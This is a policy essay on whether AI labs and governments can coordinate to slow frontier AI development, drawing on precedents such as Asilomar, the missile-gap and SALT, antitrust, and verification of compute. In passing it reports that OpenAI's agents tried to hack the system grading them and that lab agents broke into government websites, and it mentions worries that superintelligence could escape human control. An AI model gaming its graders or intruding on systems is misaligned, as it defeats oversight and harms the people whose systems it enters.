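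As far as historians know, everyone complied with the moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The American government issued its own rules in 1976.

The biologists were rivals, because scientific credit goes to whoever publishes first, but several things made it easier to stop. Only a few laboratories had mastered the technique, and their leaders knew each other. Many of the laboratories depended on the same government agency for money. The pause covered a few kinds of experiment and lasted seven months. An accident would have infected the scientists and their neighbours first, so they shared the danger. Hardly anybody was making money from the work yet.

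That last advantage soon disappeared. Genentech, the first important company in the field, opened in 1976. A year later, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing Harvard to copy the insulin gene, used material the government had not yet approved. The scientists destroyed the results and started again, but the contest had strained the rules within about a year. The pause also did not affect secret work. Soviet biologists attended the Asilomar meeting while their government was preparing to use the same methods for weapons.

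The research group AI Impacts collects similar cases of restraint in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. In each, somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of possible harm to others. The group's *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of these cases. Cooling the planet by scattering particles in the upper atmosphere might be worth trillions of dollars a year and cost a few billion, yet scientists and campaigners have stopped even small experiments. Several countries have banned nuclear power or made it much more expensive. Drug companies didn't deliberately infect volunteers to test the first Covid vaccines, although doing so might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner.

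In all three cases, social norms outweighed very large benefits, often with the help of regulators. Prominent scientists have much influence over such norms while a field is small, and they can also undo them. After the editor of a climate journal broke the taboo on research into cooling the planet, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

But none of these technologies involved much of a race. Italy gave up nuclear reactors without falling under French power. AI Impacts' own main doubt is whether anyone could have collected most of the benefits, and so whether anyone was tempted. The three cases are evidence against the claim that people always build whatever is valuable, but they are weaker evidence on whether people will hold back when a rival might not.

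### When the rival mattered

| Race | What people believed about the rival | What was true | What happened to the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | Germany might get there first | Germany gave up a full-scale effort in 1942, as the Americans learned by late 1944 | No slowdown |
| American missiles | Several hundred Soviet missiles by 1961 | Between 4 and 25, as the Americans learned in 1961 | The force grew 26-fold by 1967 |
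| American hydrogen bomb | The Soviet Union could build one | It had been studying the idea since 1948 | A crash programme from 1950 |
| Soviet biological weapons | America was cheating | America had stopped in 1969 | The programme grew for most of two decades |
| American Moon landing | The Soviet Union was ahead | It had no approved landing programme until 1964 and then fell behind | Spending fell from 1966 |
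| American supersonic airliner | Europe and the Soviet Union were ahead | They were | Congress cancelled it in 1971 |
| Recombinant DNA | Other laboratories might publish first | They paused too | The riskiest work stopped for seven months |

Rivals had more influence on the start of these projects than on their continuation. The hydrogen bomb, the Moon landing and the American airliner each became urgent within weeks or months of news about a competitor, and the atomic bomb would probably have come later without the fear of Germany. When the Americans learned that they had overestimated Germany's bomb project and the Soviet missile force, they found other reasons to continue.

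The Moon landing differed from the atomic bomb and the missile buildup because hardly anyone with power wanted it for its own sake. The bomb could be used against Japan and might intimidate the Soviet Union, and the Air Force and its allies in Congress wanted missiles whatever the latest estimate of Soviet missile numbers was. Whether a project slows when the rival disappears therefore depends on how many people have other reasons to want what it produces.

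It also matters who can stop a race. Congress debated the airliner in public and had to vote on its funding, while very few people knew enough to question the atomic bomb or the hydrogen bomb. Belfield argues that secrecy helped to keep both of the mistaken races he describes going. Rotblat couldn't tell his colleagues why he was leaving the Manhattan Project, and Army and Navy doubts about the missile gap got little attention in the 1950s. The intelligence that disproved the gap was at first too secret to share with most of the people whose plans assumed the gap was real.

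If these patterns hold for AI, losing China as a rival would slow the American labs less than the Soviet failure slowed NASA, because the labs' customers and investors would still want better models. But Washington might become more willing to restrain the labs, just as support for the Moon programme faded.

But seven cases can't establish a rule, and people remember these because they are striking. When a reader objected that Belfield had discussed two overestimated rivals at length and the underestimated ones only briefly, he answered that he meant to write a cautionary tale and hadn't tried to measure which mistake is more common. Most American officials underestimated the Soviet Union, for example, and were surprised by its atomic bomb in 1949, though York notes that atomic scientists had predicted the Soviets would need four or five years, and they needed just over four. AI Impacts lists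 many other technologies that people may have passed up, from airships to human genetic engineering, but has not yet investigated them.

Mistakes about rivals may be more common with AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) cites the engineer Missy Cummings's warning that a country can easily fake progress in AI and so lead others to chase something that doesn't exist. But outsiders can test a released model, which they couldn't do with a Soviet missile. A new "gap" could most easily arise over unreleased models and secret projects.

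AI is also financed differently from the projects that slowed down. The Moon landing brought in almost no revenue, and the American airliner never got far enough to earn any. Both needed politicians to vote for more money every year, so they were at risk once enough politicians lost interest. The leading AI labs already have large revenues from customers. Nuclear power is a closer comparison because plant owners could sell their electricity, but governments still slowed it down with safety rules and bans that applied to every operator in the country.

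## What a joint slowdown requires, among firms and among states

A common rule for AI, like the ones that slowed nuclear power, would need a measurable limit, a way to check compliance, a penalty for violations, and protection against developers who stay outside it. Labs that want to agree on such a rule among themselves also need legal permission, because American law restricts agreements between competitors.

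The penalty is worth little without good checks. In the prisoner's dilemma with risks of 10% and 20%, where a joint pause is worth 45 to a lab and racing alone 90, a penalty just over 45 is enough only if every breach is detected. A regulator can raise the penalty, but can't take more than a company has. If a lab that gets caught loses everything, racing alone is worth 90 times its chance of escaping, so inspectors have to catch more than half of all breaches to deter a lab that expects its rival to pause. A lab that expects its rival to race will race too unless the chance of being caught is above about 78%. Between 50% and 78%, the labs are in an assurance game, so they still need some trust even with fairly good enforcement.

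### What the labs have asked for

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) found their wording careful and slightly vague. Some signers were blunter elsewhere. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said survival depends on slowing down together.

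In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each lab, a step Anthropic accepted without waiting for the others. Labs in democracies would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democracies would seek limits together with authoritarian states. He compared a speed limit on AI's self-improvement to the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles and thought such a limit was barely possible, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

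In his November essay, he calls for a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists the five principles he proposes. Developers would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it, using it internally or releasing it, and would make serious incidents public. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models. Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees. A lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. The agency could also stop the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards didn't match its capabilities.

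Altman and Brockman published their own post a few hours later. They want to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and to raise that limit as safety methods improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The post says shared standards would keep cautious labs from ending up "at a competitive disadvantage" (quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*).

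| Proposal | Limit on progress | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | None yet | Left for later | Left for later |
| Amodei | A 60-to-90-day wait between generations, and safeguards that match capabilities | Government, licensed auditors and evaluators inside the labs | An agency can halt training or release |
| Altman and Brockman | A rising ceiling on intelligence | Published scores and independent evaluations | None stated |
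| White House Accord | None | The company's own team and board, and an outside auditor | None |

According to UA.News, the two companies differ mainly on who would enforce the rules, since OpenAI gives the government no defined role. They also seem to disagree about the danger. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes careful developers can build AI safely. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that Altman and Brockman argue even a perfectly aligned superintelligence might escape human control, and that they would rather never build one than give up that control. Amodei's proposal would restrict a lab much sooner, although OpenAI's position is stricter in principle.

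thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone took part. His answer would help to show which game he thinks he is in. If he would accept such a pause, only the other developers stand in the way. If he would refuse because the benefits of AI are too great, then a complete stop is something he doesn't want on any terms, and the coordination failure concerns only how fast to go.

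### Choosing something to measure

OpenAI proposes to measure intelligence mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a passage of *N* pieces a total probability of *P*, its perplexity is

(1/*P*)^(1/*N*)

and a lower number means better prediction. OpenAI says it will publish its own results. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs calculate the number differently, which makes comparison hard. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of one in 2³⁶. A lab that divides the passage into 12 pieces gets a perplexity of 8, and one that divides it into 18 gets 4, though the models predict equally well. A regulator could solve this by testing all models on the same secret text and scoring them per character.

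Progress that perplexity doesn't measure would be harder to deal with. Reinforcement learning, better tools or more time to think can make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab could stay within a perplexity limit while its systems became far more capable, which may be why OpenAI wants other tests as well.

Amodei's waiting period is simpler because it requires measuring only time. With a 90-day wait, a lab could use each new model to build the next at most about four times a year, however good AI became at research. That would slow a lab moderately today, and a great deal if AI could otherwise produce a successor every two weeks. But the rule limits the number of steps, not their size, so a lab could respond by making each one larger.

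The law could also cap the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. UA.News reports that Amodei considered this and preferred safety requirements tied to what a model can do. Computing power is easier to measure, but a model's abilities are a better guide to its danger. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly proposes thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to create severe risks, with incentives for companies once they cross one. Such thresholds need trustworthy tests. In July OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system grading them, so a regulator can't just assume a model's score is accurate.

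### Inspectors and the companies they inspect

Amodei thinks evaluators inside the labs are the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. According to Infobae, Anthropic would let them publish without its editorial control. It could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they make it look bad. This could answer the complaint that nobody outside Anthropic can check its six-week delay.

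But inspectors can depend too much on the company they inspect. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine points out that METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. None of this shows that either evaluator is biased, but a regulator could remove most of the suspicion by charging every lab a fee and choosing the evaluators itself.

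Even an independent inspector has to decide what counts as a breach. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety research, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work rather than capability work. The two are hard to separate because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful for research. thezvi worries that companies could game risk reports too, and says Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's law and another that it takes more seriously.

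The White House Accord of 29 September includes some of the same measures but no limit on speed. Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check those controls, work with an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole system. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a sentence saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

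Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord is not a law and provides for no common government-appointed auditor or standard testing method. Two labs could therefore both pass their audits after very different tests. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that Trump called the arrangement "self-policing". The controls could reduce accidents such as the July attack, and the audits could get companies used to outside scrutiny, but Gan doesn't expect either to slow the race.

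### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act treats some joint research more leniently, but it would only partly protect a pacing agreement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had already raised the problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated pause.

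American courts have seen somewhat similar antitrust cases. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main carmakers for conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. The labs would be delaying something hazardous rather than a remedy like the carmakers' equipment, but the labs' lawyers couldn't be sure that a judge would care about the difference.

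The government also withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that officials asked for comments on new ones in early 2026 but hadn't issued any. Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let the labs discuss joint limits on their pace. Miller's (2026) *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* reports that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the idea within hours. But lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies asked whether a waiver would strengthen the biggest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

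Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that Sacks told the labs to "stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". He is right that a lab can slow down on its own without an antitrust waiver. Congress could also make all the labs slow down without one, because companies that obey a law aren't making an agreement with each other. The antitrust problem arises when the labs promise one another to slow down.

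Alaga and Schuett describe such an arrangement in *Coordinated pausing*. When one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, it and the other developers pause certain work until they have suitable safeguards. This scheme could start sooner than a law and respond to specific evidence, but it would work much better with the government's approval. It also couldn't bind a lab that refused to join, which is why Amodei considers regulation the most effective form of pacing.

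### Whether the rules would protect the biggest labs

Critics who allege regulatory capture say the leading labs want rules that will keep out competitors. Townhall argues that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb and a start-up can't. For example, if a hypothetical audit cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a company with $100 million in annual sales.

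Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic is trying to raise its rivals' costs, because the evaluators it has accepted give it an advantage only if the state imposes them on everyone else. The article says Anthropic plays both roles in what the economist Bruce Yandle called "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because they could sell more illegally.

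In October, the leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress gave critics more to criticize. UA.News reports that a lobbyist for the company promised to revise the draft, including the part on whether federal rules would override state rules. A weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws would suit the whole industry.

Parts of the charge have good replies. Amodei's proposal covers only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would never pay for these audits. The November essay would keep state laws and existing liability for harm, and would not protect companies from lawsuits merely because they had followed the rules. Townhall had complained in September that Amodei ignored liability. UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who says real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public.

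Sacks also predicted "long queues" of models waiting for approval and a handicap in competing with China. Fortune (2026) responded with computer scientist Stuart Russell's joke that a sandwich shop in San Francisco faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. The city still has more than 3,000 restaurants, which shows that regulation and competition can coexist, though a restaurant doesn't have to keep up with a rival that improves every few months.

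A waiting period might even hurt the leaders most. If it applies only to models that advance the frontier, a lab that is catching up can carry on while the leader waits. The effect of safety requirements tied to capabilities is less clear. Townhall says that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so the leaders would reach a capability threshold first and could sell their models while Meta was still trying to meet the requirements. Meta might never meet them with an open model, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded.

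If the AI race is a coordination failure, each lab wants to slow down only if the others must, so we would expect labs to ask the state to bind them all. The same request would also suit a leader who wants to stay ahead. We can't tell from OpenAI's history which explanation is right. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published long before the present commercial boom, suggested a common yearly limit on the growth of AI's capabilities and favored leaving smaller developers unregulated. But OpenAI was the clear leader in 2023, so the limit could also have helped it stay ahead.

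The terms a lab accepts are better evidence of its motives than its request for limits. A lab that mainly wants to escape a race should accept fees that rise with revenue, evaluators it doesn't choose, and limits that most restrict whoever is ahead. Amodei has accepted some such terms, at least on paper. He is also asking for an agency with the power to stop training, which could hurt Anthropic far more than an audit. Altman and Brockman haven't said what would happen to a lab that broke their limits, so it's hard to tell what OpenAI is willing to give up.

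### How one country could check another's training

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese labs. For now, Amodei wants to restrict their access to chips, and thezvi reports that he supports three bills to do this. A joint slowdown would instead require each government to check the other's labs. In 2023 OpenAI proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, and said that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way".

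Large training runs are hard to hide. To do 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in 90 days with Nvidia H100 chips, each of which manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a developer would need about 320,000 chips. With their cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 450 megawatts, as much as several hundred thousand American homes. The buildings, cooling plant and power lines are visible in satellite images. The American rule on rented computing power begins at 760 chips, which would need more than a century to do the same work.

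Inspectors could also count chips, because a few factories make nearly all the most advanced ones. They could register each chip when it leaves the factory and later visit data centres to check that the registered chips are there. Counting will become harder as China makes more of its own chips. To the extent that export controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, they make a later agreement harder to verify.

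In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips are being used for, which their location alone doesn't show. Chips would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would then pick some chips at random and repeat short stretches of the training to check that the fingerprints matched the record. They wouldn't have to check many chips. If a lab used 1% of its chips for secret training, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those chips.

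Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. A government could collect undeclared chips or divide a training run among many small sites, and more efficient training methods would make both easier. If researchers cut the computing power needed for a given model by two thirds each year, the run that took 320,000 chips would take about 36,000 after two years and 4,000 after four. Those 4,000 chips would need less than six megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building could use without attracting attention. A limit on computing power therefore has to fall over time to stay equally effective, and it becomes harder to check as it falls.

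Some AI work leaves almost no outward trace. A satellite can't detect a researcher discovering a better training method, and reinforcement learning looks much like serving customers because it consists largely of running a model and scoring its answers. Amodei's waiting period is especially hard to check from outside, because the same model on the same chips could be repairing software or designing its successor. American evaluators with access to a lab's records could tell the difference, but an agreement between states would require Beijing and Washington each to open such records to foreigners. The two governments would therefore probably have to begin with a cruder limit, such as a cap on very large training runs.

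### What the missile treaties limited

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites for shooting down missiles, with at most 100 interceptors at each. An interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. For years the Soviet Union had refused the inspections Washington wanted, because it considered them spying. By 1972 each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

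The negotiators of the interim agreement limited launchers but not warheads, because satellites could photograph a silo but couldn't show how many warheads were inside the missile. The number of American missile warheads more than tripled during the 1970s. Similarly, AI could keep advancing under a limit on data centres if labs put their effort into better methods instead.

SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with this through a counting rule. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. Both sides could observe the tests, so nobody had to look inside the missiles. An AI treaty could similarly count every large cluster of suitable chips as a training cluster unless its owner let inspectors confirm otherwise. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both countries largely kept to its limits for several years.

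The ABM Treaty also shows how much time matters for enforcement. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one. The Soviet government admitted the breach only in 1989. The United States could tolerate the long dispute because a nationwide missile defence would have taken many years to build and one radar gave little advantage. Neither country could appeal to a court. The penalty for cheating was that the other side could give six months' notice, leave the treaty and start building. If an AI lab could gain a decisive lead in a few months, inspectors would have to find a secret project within weeks for the threat of withdrawal to work.

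Satellite surveillance alone didn't produce the 1972 arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Americans had been photographing Soviet missile sites since the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union was far behind in missiles and wouldn't have accepted a freeze. By 1972 it had more launchers than the United States. China is now behind in AI, and a treaty that froze both countries at their current levels would keep China behind permanently. A ceiling that Chinese labs could still reach would suit Beijing better, but the United States would then give up its lead, and better inspections can't resolve that conflict.

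### Washington and Beijing in 2026

After Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to the American account, both sides had agreed to that term. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement a day later. This small difference suggests that the two governments hadn't settled whether they were discussing superintelligence or AI in general.

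An incident channel is useful even between governments that don't trust each other. UA.News reports that AI agents from American labs broke into government websites in the United States and Australia. The next ones might break into a Chinese system, and Beijing would then need to know quickly whether the intrusion was deliberate. Neither side has to slow down or admit inspectors for the channel to work. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the first limits on their long-range missiles nine years later.

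The day after the White House announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press reported. The two governments met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day American limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect. At the end of November, Amodei praised the White House's progress with China, naming the hotline and its encouragement of further cooperation, neither of which limits how fast anyone develops AI.

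Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would need agreement from several well-resourced labs in more than one country, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as an extremely complex form of arms control. Tech Trenches dismisses Anthropic's conditional offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The criticism is fair if nobody works to meet the conditions. But in an assurance game, a conditional offer is the only sensible kind, and somebody has to make one before anyone can accept it.

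Governments that refuse to slow down because of a rival may be in a real conflict with it, or the two sides may only distrust each other. Their public statements fit both explanations. A refusal also may not last. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected American appeals to limit missile defences because he thought it immoral to object to a country defending itself. Five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty, which limited those defences.

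A government's response to a specific offer would reveal more about its motives than its statements do. Another government could propose to cap its largest training runs for six months if the first did the same, with inspections on both sides. If only distrust kept the first government from slowing down, it would bargain over the inspections. A government that wanted to win would probably object to any version of them, though it might also bargain to gain time.
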